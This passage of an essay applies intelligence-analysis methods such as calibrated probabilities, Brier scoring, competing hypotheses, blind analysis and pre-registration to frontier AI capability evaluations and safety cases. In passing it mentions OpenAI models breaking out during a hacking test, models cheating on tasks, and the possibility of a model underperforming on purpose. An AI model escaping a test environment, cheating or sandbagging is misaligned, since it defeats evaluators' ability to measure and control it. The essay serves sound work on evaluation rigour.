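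Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) proposed giving each probability phrase a numerical range. "Probable" would mean about 75 per cent, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93 per cent, give or take 6. The CIA did not adopt the scale at the time (Dhami, *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, 2018).

Vague wording can do harm even when everyone is honest. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, American military reviewers put the plan's chance of success at about 30 per cent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. The general who wrote the report had expected readers to understand "fair" as meaning not very good.

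Marchio writes in *If the Weatherman Can* that in the 1970s the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) examined 379 declassified national estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found numerical probabilities of any kind in only 4 per cent. Another 18 per cent discussed several possible outcomes without indicating, even in words, how probable each one was.

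After the Iraq failure, Congress demanded better standards, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, responded with a directive called ICD 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts two interchangeable sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
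| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Even this coarse scale would have improved Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 by separating employees who saw a 2 per cent chance that the model crossed the threshold from those who saw a 40 per cent chance.

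A probability scale is useful only if readers apply it, and most don't look it up. *Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing than Numbers* (Wintle et al., 2019) tested how 924 people interpreted statements that used the ICD 203 probability terms. Their interpretations matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time without guidance, and 66 per cent of the time when the range appeared in brackets next to the term. Putting the same ranges behind a link or in a pop-up did not help much.

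Another approach is to change the ranges to fit what people already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such scales from Americans' answers and tested them on British and Australian readers of climate reports. The readers' estimates fell within the new ranges 41 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 27 per cent for the official climate scale. Some of the improvement came from widening the ranges. "Very likely" officially meant above 90 per cent, but the new versions started at 65 or 75. In one version, "likely" began at 45 per cent, so it could describe an event with a less than even chance of happening.

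Putting estimates into words also discards information that forecasters have. Rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to ranges like those in ICD 203 made them less accurate. Analysts still resist using numbers. Dhami reports that Canadian analysts worried that numbers would mislead readers by looking too precise, and that managers would use them to judge performance. Giving a range, such as 60 to 75 per cent, addresses the worry about precision. For readers, being able to judge analysts' performance is a reason to use numbers.

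### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how well supported that probability is. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat a high-confidence estimate as one that new information would change very little. An evaluator might give two models the same 60 per cent chance of passing a hacking test after studying the first for months and the second for an afternoon. New information could easily change the estimate for the second model.

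Agencies often confuse confidence with likelihood. A 2007 national intelligence estimate carefully explained the difference, then judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 uses of "confidence" in its main judgements. All of them conveyed how probable a statement was, and none was paired with a separate likelihood. A reader could not tell whether the analysts thought the halt was 80 or 99 per cent probable.

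ICD 203 now bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but that has not solved the problem, according to a 2019 research note that ODNI released in 2024. Most agencies used the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed on how to choose between them. All gave most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether somebody might be deceiving them. Most reports seemed to get "moderate" by default.

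In an invented example that the note presents as nonsensical, analysts judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgement. The same check is useful for evaluators, because poor testing can't justify a probability close to 0 or 100 per cent, although strong earlier evidence might.

### Keeping score

ICD 203 requires analysts to make accurate judgements, but the officials who grade intelligence reports against the directive skip that standard because accuracy is hard to determine. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes how two graders score each of the other standards from 0 to 3 and a third person reviews the result. A report can meet all of those other standards and still be wrong. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an editorial, summarises research by Marcoci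 and colleagues, which found that single graders applied the standards unreliably and that a dependable grade required at least three graders.

The Brier score measures accuracy directly. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is:

(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose an evaluator gives an 80 per cent chance that some AI model will break into a test network by June, and a 30 per cent chance that a model with public weights will do so. If only a closed model succeeds, the forecasts score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, an average of 0.065. Someone who answered 50 per cent to both questions would average 0.25. But if a model with public weights succeeds too, the second forecast scores 0.49 and the evaluator's average rises to 0.265, which is worse than 0.25. The evaluator reasoned equally well in both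 cases, so it takes many forecasts to separate skill from luck.

The score also rewards honesty. An evaluator who believes an event has a 60 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and a worse score of 0.40 by claiming to be certain. If evaluators were instead scored on the share of calls they got right, as in a batting average, rounding 60 per cent up to 100 would not lower their score.

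Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "10 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide when to take an umbrella. Good forecasters also discriminate, giving much higher probabilities of rain on wet days than on dry ones.

#### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

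*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and subject experts later recorded what happened. In 94 per cent of cases, the probability was on the correct side of 50 per cent. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall rate at which the events occurred would have scored 0.240.

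The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 per cent to 90 and 90 per cent to 100, which reduced the average distance from perfect calibration from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they chose the correction using the same forecasts on which they tested it, so it might work less well on new ones. Changing 90 per cent to 100 is also dangerous when assessing the chance of a catastrophe.

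The sample left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were worded too loosely to determine the outcome. When Mandel and Barnes included these with partial scores, the average score was still only 0.090. They extended the work in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words. It again found that the analysts were well calibrated but underconfident, and it found no support for the idea that they did well mainly because the topics were easy.

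These results suggest that intelligence analysts can do better than they did on the missile gap and Iraq. But most of the Canadian forecasts were about whether political events would happen within about a year. The analysts who misjudged Iraq were estimating something hidden, which is closer to what AI evaluators do, and people who are good at forecasting elections and wars may be no better than others at that.

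#### Objections to scoring

In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that agencies should routinely score their estimates. Analysts would learn which way they tend to err, and managers could find out whether lengthy reviews improve the estimates. A good analyst who got one famous question wrong could point to their overall record. Scoring would also reduce the temptation to exaggerate a threat to get policymakers' attention.

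Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that intelligence estimates can be scored even if, as sceptics object, every question is unique, because the aim is to assess the analysts rather than to work out the true probability of one event. They add that unique questions are the reason agencies need good judgement in the first place. Estimates written in words can be scored too, since an agency can count "likely" as the middle of its official range for that word. A CIA official once guessed that scoring nearly twenty years of estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 judgements, a workload that five people could have kept up with by each checking one judgement per working day.

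The difficulty of the questions is a bigger problem. Someone predicting coin tosses can't expect a Brier score better than 0.25, while someone predicting whether the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace can expect a better score, about 0.07, with no more skill. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore compare only analysts who work on similar subjects. Even then, the Brier score gives analysts a reason to report honest probabilities but not to choose good questions. An AI evaluator could get an excellent score by repeatedly predicting that no model would solve the hardest test within a week.

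Scoring past assessments also leaves out the questions that nobody thought to ask. In 1951, British officials reviewed 36 of their assessments of communist intentions and rated 25 as correct, eight as not yet wrong and three as wrong. But according to Riehle, British intelligence had completely missed both the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South. The reviewers admitted that they had worded some answers loosely enough to leave a wide margin of error.

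Scoring estimates has an advantage over inquiries in detecting politicization, because it doesn't depend on analysts' accounts of whether pressure affected them. It can reveal a long run of errors in one direction even if nobody noticed any pressure, but it can't show whether politics, habit or a shared mistaken assumption caused them.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer's best-known remedy for confirmation bias is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who disagree, and then lists the evidence, including any that would be expected but is missing. The analyst then makes a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, works across each row to mark whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis, and drops the items that fit all of them equally well.

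Next, the analyst tries to reject hypotheses and provisionally prefers the one with the least evidence against it, since a wrong hypothesis can have plenty of evidence in its favour. The analyst then checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two pieces of evidence that might be mistaken. The final report should say how likely each hypothesis is and what future observations would change the ranking.

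Here is an invented example, in which a model has failed all 20 attempts to break into a test network:

| Evidence | The model lacks the skill | The token budget was too small | The network is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 runs failed | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Several runs were still progressing when their tokens ran out | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| A human expert completed the same network last week | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
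| The model did badly on short hacking tasks with a generous budget | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The grid shows that the headline result, 20 failures out of 20, doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. It also shows the method's limits. The faulty network has two marks against it and the other hypotheses have one each, so an analyst can't choose among the others by counting marks. A careful analyst would estimate likelihood ratios to judge how strong each mark is, and would rerun the test with more tokens.

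Mandel and Tetlock object that ACH never defines "consistent". One analyst might take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third just that the two seem to go together. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that ranking hypotheses by probability draws attention away from unlikely but disastrous ones. That matters in danger testing, where a 10 per cent chance that a model is over a threshold may be the most important finding.

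#### Does it work?

Heuer did not test ACH in experiments. In 2010, when members of an online discussion suggested such tests, he replied that common sense was enough to show the value of considering several hypotheses and looking for inconsistent evidence. Mandel and Tetlock find this ironic because Heuer had spent his career warning analysts against trusting their intuitions.

Other people did test analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis*, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work as they liked on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. Analysts trained in ACH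 did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

In another experiment, which Mandel and Tetlock describe, analysts using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were more prone than untrained colleagues to change a probability when a hypothesis was split into parts. The estimated probability that a model has a dangerous skill should not go up because an evaluator lists three separate ways of using it. Accuracy improved when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaged the analysts' answers.

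The experiments are small, so they could have missed a real benefit. As Heuer said, an artificial exercise may also not resemble real analysis, where teams argue over a grid for days. Still, the analysts in these studies had trouble following a method designed for them. An AI evaluator could use the grid to record which explanations the team considered, but should not cite it as proof that the conclusion is unbiased.

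Averaging has limits as well, since it can't help if all the evaluators at a company overrate its elicitation.

### Devil's advocates and Team B

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured conclusion without necessarily believing the criticism. The management researcher Charles Schwenk reviewed experiments on the method in 1990 and found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on one expert's recommendation. But in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people thought more originally when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced a devil's advocate, who could lead them to think up more support for their own view.

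Israel's military intelligence created a devil's-advocate office after the surprise attack of 1973, but Hamas's attack in October 2023 still surprised the country. This failure shows that an agency can have an official dissenter and still not act on a warning. It doesn't prove the office useless, because nobody can list the mistakes it prevented.

Bringing in people who sincerely disagree avoids the problem of role-playing, but they bring their own politics. By 1976, critics such as Wohlstetter had been saying for years that the CIA underestimated Soviet forces. A board of presidential advisers pressed for an outside check, and the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let three groups of outsiders analyse the same secret evidence as the agency's own analysts. Two groups studied air defences and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet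 strategic aims and became famous as Team B.

Team B reasonably criticised the CIA's analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. But Team B's organisers had deliberately chosen people known for taking a darker view of the Soviet threat, and its reasoning had serious faults. For example, Team B found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, yet it suggested that the navy might already have deployed one. A search is no use as evidence if finding a system and failing to find one both count as signs of danger. Team B also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as it actually had.

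Garthoff, who had worked on the official estimates, later judged that almost all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections always made the threat look bigger. A CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates written from 1974 to 1986 already overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, so Team B was pushing the CIA to overstate the threat further.

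Newspapers reported Team B's conclusions before Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977, and several of its members campaigned publicly for higher defence spending. The exercise clearly changed what the public heard. Its effect on the CIA's conclusions is less certain, because the official estimate that year was also gloomier than earlier ones and historians disagree about why.

Mandel and Tetlock argue that intelligence agencies treat bias as something to reduce, but that a correction can help only if an agency knows which way its estimates are wrong and by how much. Warning analysts about overconfidence may make them underconfident instead. Similarly, an AI company that hires only critics who expect danger will find the weaknesses in its reassuring arguments but not in its alarming ones. It could hire a second team to argue that the danger is smaller, give both teams the same test records,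 and ask each for probabilities that somebody can check later.

### An evaluation finding, rewritten

Suppose that a developer tests a model 20 times on a simulated company network, the model fails every time, and the developer writes: "Our testing indicates that the model does not pose a significant cyber risk." Nobody could ever show this sentence to be wrong, because it doesn't define "significant" or give a probability. Using the advice in ICD 203, and Friedman and Zeckhauser's idea of confidence, the developer could have written this:

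| Part | Invented finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | A skilled outside team with three months, 500 million tokens per run and a version without safeguards will not get this saved model to complete the test network unaided |
| Probability | 70 per cent |
| Confidence | Moderate: another month of our own testing could move the estimate to anywhere between 50 and 85 per cent |
| Assumptions | The network has no fault that blocks a working attack; the model was not underperforming on purpose; our tools are about as good as the outside team's would be |
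| Strongest contrary evidence | In 3 of the 20 runs, the model was still reaching new machines when it used up its 50 million tokens |
| What would change the judgement | One complete attack without human help would disprove the claim; 20 more failures at 500 million tokens, with no new progress, would raise the probability to about 85 per cent |

The original sentence and the table describe the same 20 failures, but the table shows that the developer sees a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. It also separates what the test measured from whether a real company would be in danger, which needs its own claim and probability.

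A biased developer could still state a probability of 90 per cent when the evidence justified 70. The form makes this harder to hide, because anyone can compare the probability with the contrary evidence beside it, and an outside team can try to prove the claim wrong. If nobody tries, the claim remains unresolved and should not count as a success.

### Which claims can be scored

Forecasts about public tests are the easiest to score. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy network, and one did. If AISI had given that prediction a probability of 60 per cent, its Brier score, where 0 is perfect, would have been 0.36. At 95 per cent, it would have been 0.90. Without a stated probability, nobody can tell whether AISI was badly wrong or slightly unlucky.

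| Type of claim | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|
| A model will solve a named test by a given date | Yes |
| Novices with a model will do better in a planned trial | Yes, if the trial is large enough to give a clear answer |
| A saved model lacks an ability | Only partly: a later success disproves the claim, but no number of failures proves it |
| Chinese models are eight months behind | Not as it stands, because the figure depends on the tests; a forecast that one will reach a given score by a given date can be scored |
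| An attack would have happened without the safeguards | No |
| A release carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe | Not from one release, and barely from a hundred |

When a developer wrongly concludes that a model can't do something, the mistake comes to light only if someone keeps testing that model, and few people do once a newer one is available. A developer could therefore build an impressive track record on negative findings just because nobody rechecked them.

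A warning can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. If a developer expects attacks and therefore restricts a model, and no attacks follow, the warning may have been wrong or the restriction may have worked.

Scoring is least informative about rare catastrophes. If a developer puts the risk from a release at 1 per cent, a critic puts it at 0.1 per cent, and nothing happens, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both scores are close to perfect, although the developer's estimate is ten times the critic's. If the risk really were 1 per cent each time, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of a hundred releases in a row without a catastrophe.

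## Procedures that reduce bias within an evaluation

An evaluator who must judge a new model this month can't wait years to find out how accurate their past judgements were. They can instead adapt procedures that other sciences use to limit how much people's hopes and expectations affect a single study. Most of these procedures stop people from making choices about a study when they already know what result each choice would produce.

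### Fixing the plan before the test

Pre-specification prevents evaluators from choosing a test, scoring rule or threshold because they like the result it gives. Before the evaluation, they write down the tasks, the number of runs, the token budget, the main score and what they will conclude from each possible score. They then pre-register the plan, which means depositing a dated copy on a public register or with an outside body such as UK AISI.

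Suppose evaluators compare a new model with an equally capable predecessor on ten independent benchmarks. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the chance that at least one benchmark shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the evaluators choose one main benchmark in advance, the chance of a false finding on it is 5 per cent.

Medicine offers some evidence that choosing outcomes in advance matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease (cited in MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015). They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the main American trial register opened, but in only two of the 25 published later. Researchers may have been picking favourable outcomes in the earlier period, but improvements in ordinary care also made it harder for a new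 drug to show a benefit.

Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome of their laboratory trial of novices, so readers would have noticed if the paper had led with the more favourable result for growing cells.

A plan can still be biased, because a developer can choose a test it expects the model to fail. Developers also test saved versions of a model throughout training, so they may be able to predict the result by the time they write the plan. They should write the plan before the first of those tests, or list the results they have already seen. CAISI published no dated list of this kind for its DeepSeek V4 benchmarks.

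People often leave out the decision rule, as Anthropic did when it surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6.

### Hiding the results until the method is settled

Evaluators can't foresee every fault in their data, so even a good plan leaves some decisions for later. Blind analysis lets them make those decisions after looking at the data but before they know the result. This matters because people who can see the answer tend to look harder for mistakes when they dislike it. In a blind analysis, scientists work on altered data and don't learn their results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). They also finish debugging their programs before seeing the results, according to a passage from MacCoun and Perlmutter's article quoted by Christensen of the research-transparency group BITSS. Inside Higher Ed reports that physicists in several fields already work this way.

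Blinding an analysis takes at least two people. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* describes a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who designs the analysis. In a capability evaluation, the data manager could run a new model, its predecessor and a competitor's model on the same tasks, then replace their names with letters. The analyst would decide which runs to void and how to treat cheating without knowing which model's score each decision would raise. An analyst who couldn't see how METR's three treatments of cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have to choose one on its merits.

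Graders may still identify a disguised model, since people who read a lot of model output learn to recognise each company's style. Automated grading doesn't solve this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably. Some people also can't work blind, such as those who watch a hacking test in case the model breaks out, as OpenAI's models did in July. But the people who score the runs afterwards don't need to know which model they are scoring.

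mathbabe's *Debiasing techniques in science* (2015), a post on a data science blog, raises a harder problem. Data scientists often explore their data to find out what story it tells, and it is unclear how they could do that blind. Evaluators explore in the same way when they read logs to learn why a model failed. They could explore half the runs openly, use them to settle the method, and then apply it to the other half, though this would leave them with a smaller sample.

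MacCoun and Perlmutter wanted researchers to test how well blinding works in different fields instead of assuming that it works. They also recognised that investigators have little incentive to adopt a method that makes it harder to get the results they want. The incentive is even weaker for a company weeks away from a launch.

### Equal effort and equal checking

Evaluators can bias a comparison by working harder on one side of it. A developer that spends weeks tuning its tools for a coding benchmark and an afternoon on a hacking test will make its model look both useful and harmless. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if the human experts used as a baseline have too little time or no reason to try, they will score too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. In their hypothetical example of good practice, experts get eight hours, internet access without AI, $200 an hour and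 a bonus for high scores.

Evaluators can avoid putting more effort into one side's models by setting the staff time, attempts and tokens for each side beforehand and recording what each side actually received. Equal token budgets can be unfair to models with cheap tokens, such as DeepSeek's, so tests of dangerous capabilities are usually better if each model gets as many tokens as the relevant attacker could afford.

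Checking some results more closely than others can bias an evaluation, so a team should decide which runs to repeat and which logs to read before it sees the scores. Reading a random sample of the logs takes little time. Suppose a model fails 180 runs, and a broken tool caused 18 of the failures. A reader who checks 20 of the failed logs at random has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 18. If the tool caused only two of the failures, the chance falls to 21 per cent, so a sample can miss a rare fault.

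Anthropic could have applied the same idea to its staff survey by following up with all 16 respondents, or a random sample of them, instead of only the five who gave worrying answers.

### Showing every defensible analysis

When several analyses are equally reasonable, evaluators can run them all and publish the whole range, which stops them from presenting the most convenient one as if it were the only one. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) describe a mistake of their own. They had published a finding that a noble-sounding German surname, such as König (king), could help a person's career, but another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, analysed the same data with a better method and found no effect.

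They then helped to organise the *Many Analysts* project, in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. In the median estimate, dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card, but the estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the other direction to a very strong effect. The teams commented on each other's methods before seeing each other's results, but even after a full discussion they did not agree on a best method.

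*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper from May 2026, cites a project on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74 per cent of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34 per cent closely matched its numerical estimate. If AI trials are similar, a reanalysis is more likely to reproduce the finding that a model helps novices than the estimate of how much it helps.

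A single evaluator can analyse the same data in many ways without recruiting 29 teams. Three treatments of cheating, two sets of tasks, two rules for voiding faulty runs and two ways of averaging make 24 analyses of the same logs. If 23 of them put the model below a threshold, the conclusion hardly depends on these choices. If only 12 do, the evaluator should report that the data don't settle the question. The evaluator should not report this as a 50 per cent chance that the model is below the threshold, because the analyses are neither independent nor equally good.

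Even when evaluators run many analyses, someone has to decide which ones are defensible. In the dispute over immigration research, both sides ran many analyses and still reached opposite conclusions. A developer could also hide a worrying result among dozens of weak analyses. Evaluators can limit both problems by naming one main analysis and listing the alternatives before they see the data.

### Recording forecasts before the test

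Once people know a result, they easily come to believe they expected it. If evaluators write down a forecast before they see the results, a reviewer can tell which results surprised them and ask whether they checked the unsurprising ones less carefully.

The most useful forecasts are about how informative the test is. Before the first run, each evaluator writes down the probability of a low score if the model is over the threshold, and the probability of a low score if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is calculated from these two probabilities, so an evaluator who revised them after a low score could make the model look much safer without changing the data. With a dated forecast, they would have to explain the revision.

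The trial guidelines similarly require researchers to state the expected direction and size of every effect before collecting data. That should make it harder to rewrite expectations later, but the paper includes no experiment showing that the rule reduces their bias.

Forecasts can also introduce bias, because people who have made a prediction may want it to come true. Sealing the forecasts until the end and keeping the forecasters away from the scoring reduces this risk. Even then, if the whole team overrates its elicitation, all its forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

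### Reporting standards for benchmarks and trials

STREAM, the standard that Reed and colleagues used to grade developers' reports, is a checklist that includes many of these procedures. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks of chemical and biological capability after consulting 23 experts. Graders give a report a full point, half a point or nothing on each of the 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. STREAM doesn't cover randomised trials, for which the 2026 trial guidelines list 33 items.

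Both contain several rules against selective reporting:

| Selective practice | What STREAM asks developers to report | What the trial guidelines ask researchers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose these before the test | Fix one main outcome and the smallest effect that would matter (26) |
| Changing the scoring | Any departure from the test designer's method | Score both groups alike, and report old and new results after any change (18) |
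| Dropping awkward data | How they chose the questions, if they used only some | Set exclusion rules first, and show results with and without exclusions (11, 31) |
| Grading with a preference | Whether the graders were blind | Use blind graders, and say who else was blind (16) |
| Stopping at a good moment | The number of runs | Set numerical stopping rules (32) |
| Showing one favourable setup | Results under other conditions, or a statement that they tried none | Report checks using other reasonable analyses (29) |
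| Rewriting the plan | What would have overturned the conclusion, and whether they registered this | Register the plan and expected effects, and log every change (4, 24) |

McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a well-stated threshold. A developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, will be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score will be only minor evidence that it has the skill, and will lead to more tests. The low score is stronger evidence because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

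STREAM does not require pre-registration. A developer can earn full credit for its threshold while admitting that it chose the number after seeing the score, although readers will then know to give the threshold less weight. A badly designed test can also get full marks if the developer describes it thoroughly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

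The trial guidelines set a strict statistical threshold that could backfire in danger testing. Researchers who follow them need a P value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, to claim a new effect of AI. To keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same effect, they would need about 70 per cent more participants. The stricter threshold is sensible when a company claims that its product helps doctors, but when the question is whether a model helps people make viruses, it makes a real danger easier to miss. Researchers following the guidelines also report the size of the effect with its margin of error and call evidence "suggestive" or "strong" instead of just significant or not, which partly addresses this problem.

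Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes AI trials better, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges.

### Safety cases and defeaters

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine test results with other evidence. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case whose main claim is that deploying a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

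The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long objected that building a safety case invites confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. Barrett and colleagues share the worry and describe building a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning. For instance, a developer might test hacking ability on tasks unlikely to reveal it.

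A safety case can list "defeaters", which are reasons its argument may fail. A defeater may contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence for it, or show that the evidence doesn't support it. In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that it can take a model offline within seven days of a new type of attack, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. The evidence for the last step is a successful rehearsal. The defeater is that the company may not follow the procedure when a real shutdown would cost it money. Until someone answers the defeater, the claim about the last step is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it.

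Barrett and colleagues want the team behind the case to look for defeaters first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it, and then by outsiders. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer and the challengers to a prosecutor, and expect the two sides' biases to largely cancel out. They cite outside reviewers who discovered that a missile defence system might launch by accident. The reviewers found this partly because they did not begin with a strong belief that the system was safe.

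An AI developer holds most of the evidence and can decide how much of it the challengers see. The two sides are therefore rarely equally strong, and the comparison with a court is too optimistic. But even a weak challenger can record a defeater (a reason to doubt a claim), and later readers will notice if nobody answered it.

#### How quickly doubts add up

The seven-day claim has seven components: the three steps, an assumption about the evidence for each, and the assumption that there is no delay between steps. If the components are independent and each is true with probability p, the whole claim is true with probability p⁷, which is about 70 per cent when p is 95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues calculate that each component would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent for the claim to reach 95 per cent, which they doubt developers can achieve. The claim is also only part of a full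 safety case.

Adding any doubtful component to this calculation lowers the total, so a careful team that writes down more of its assumptions gets a worse figure than a careless one. The engineers who devised the method advise using such figures only to compare arguments and find weak points.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. They asked 50 copies of an OpenAI model, each playing an expert, and repeated the exercise ten times. The copies estimated the chance that evaluators would bias their tasks under pressure at about 66 per cent, and the answer hardly varied between repetitions. That consistency is weak evidence that 66 per cent is right, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

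### When fixed rules go out of date

Fixed rules quickly become outdated when models change within months, as AISI found with Zero Energy. A plan written in spring may rely on a test that every leading model passes by autumn. An evaluator who follows that plan will get an unbiased result that is no longer useful.

Dated amendments to the evaluation plan solve much of this problem. Researchers who follow the trial guidelines keep every version of their plan and record each departure from it as it happens. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change. A good amendment explains the change and lists the results its authors had already seen. The evaluators then report their conclusion under both the old and new rules. For example, when Anthropic lowered its warning threshold for virus protocols, its conclusion about Opus 4.6 was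 the same under both rules.

Some important evidence will be of a kind nobody foresaw, so a plan can include an indicative list. This list names the evidence that would normally count for or against a conclusion, but evaluators can add to it if they explain why. It is looser than a fixed rule, such as McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical example in which a developer raises its risk rating if at least three of five stated conditions hold.

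A loose list of what counts as evidence leaves more room for motivated reasoning, since evaluators can usually find some extra evidence for the answer they want. One compromise is to let evaluators raise a risk rating on unlisted evidence but require an outside reviewer's agreement before they lower it. This rule deliberately favours caution and will cause some false alarms, but readers will know the direction of its bias.

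### A one-page evaluation plan

In this invented plan, a developer wants to know whether a new model can take over a defended company network without human help:

| Part | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could a criminal group with $50,000 do this using the saved model without safeguards? | How well the simulated network represents real ones |
| Test | 30 runs on one network, with 100 million tokens each | Whether to add other tests, labelled as additions |
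| Elicitation | Four weeks of staff time, using a separate practice network | Which prompts and tools to try |
| Comparison | The previous model, with the same staff time and budget | Whether it needs different tools |
| Repeats | Only after an equipment failure, confirmed by someone who can't see the score | Whether an unlisted problem counts as an equipment failure |
| Checking | Read every log, with the models' names removed | How to interpret odd behaviour |
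| Main result | Number of successes, counting cheating as failure and a success through a network fault as success | Nothing |
| Other analyses | Count cheating as success; leave out runs affected by a network fault | Further analyses, labelled as unplanned |
| Forecasts | Sealed estimates of the chance of no successes if the model has the skill, and if it lacks it | The estimates themselves |
| Decision | Any success: add safeguards. No successes, and no run still advancing when its tokens ran out: below the threshold. Otherwise: double the budget and test again | Whether evidence on or beyond an indicative list justifies a higher rating |
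| Amendments | Date, reason and results already seen; conclusions under both rules | Whether to amend |

A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 30 independent runs only about 4 per cent of the time. The plan therefore protects reasonably well against bad luck, while the elicitation budget and the forecasts address the possibility that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

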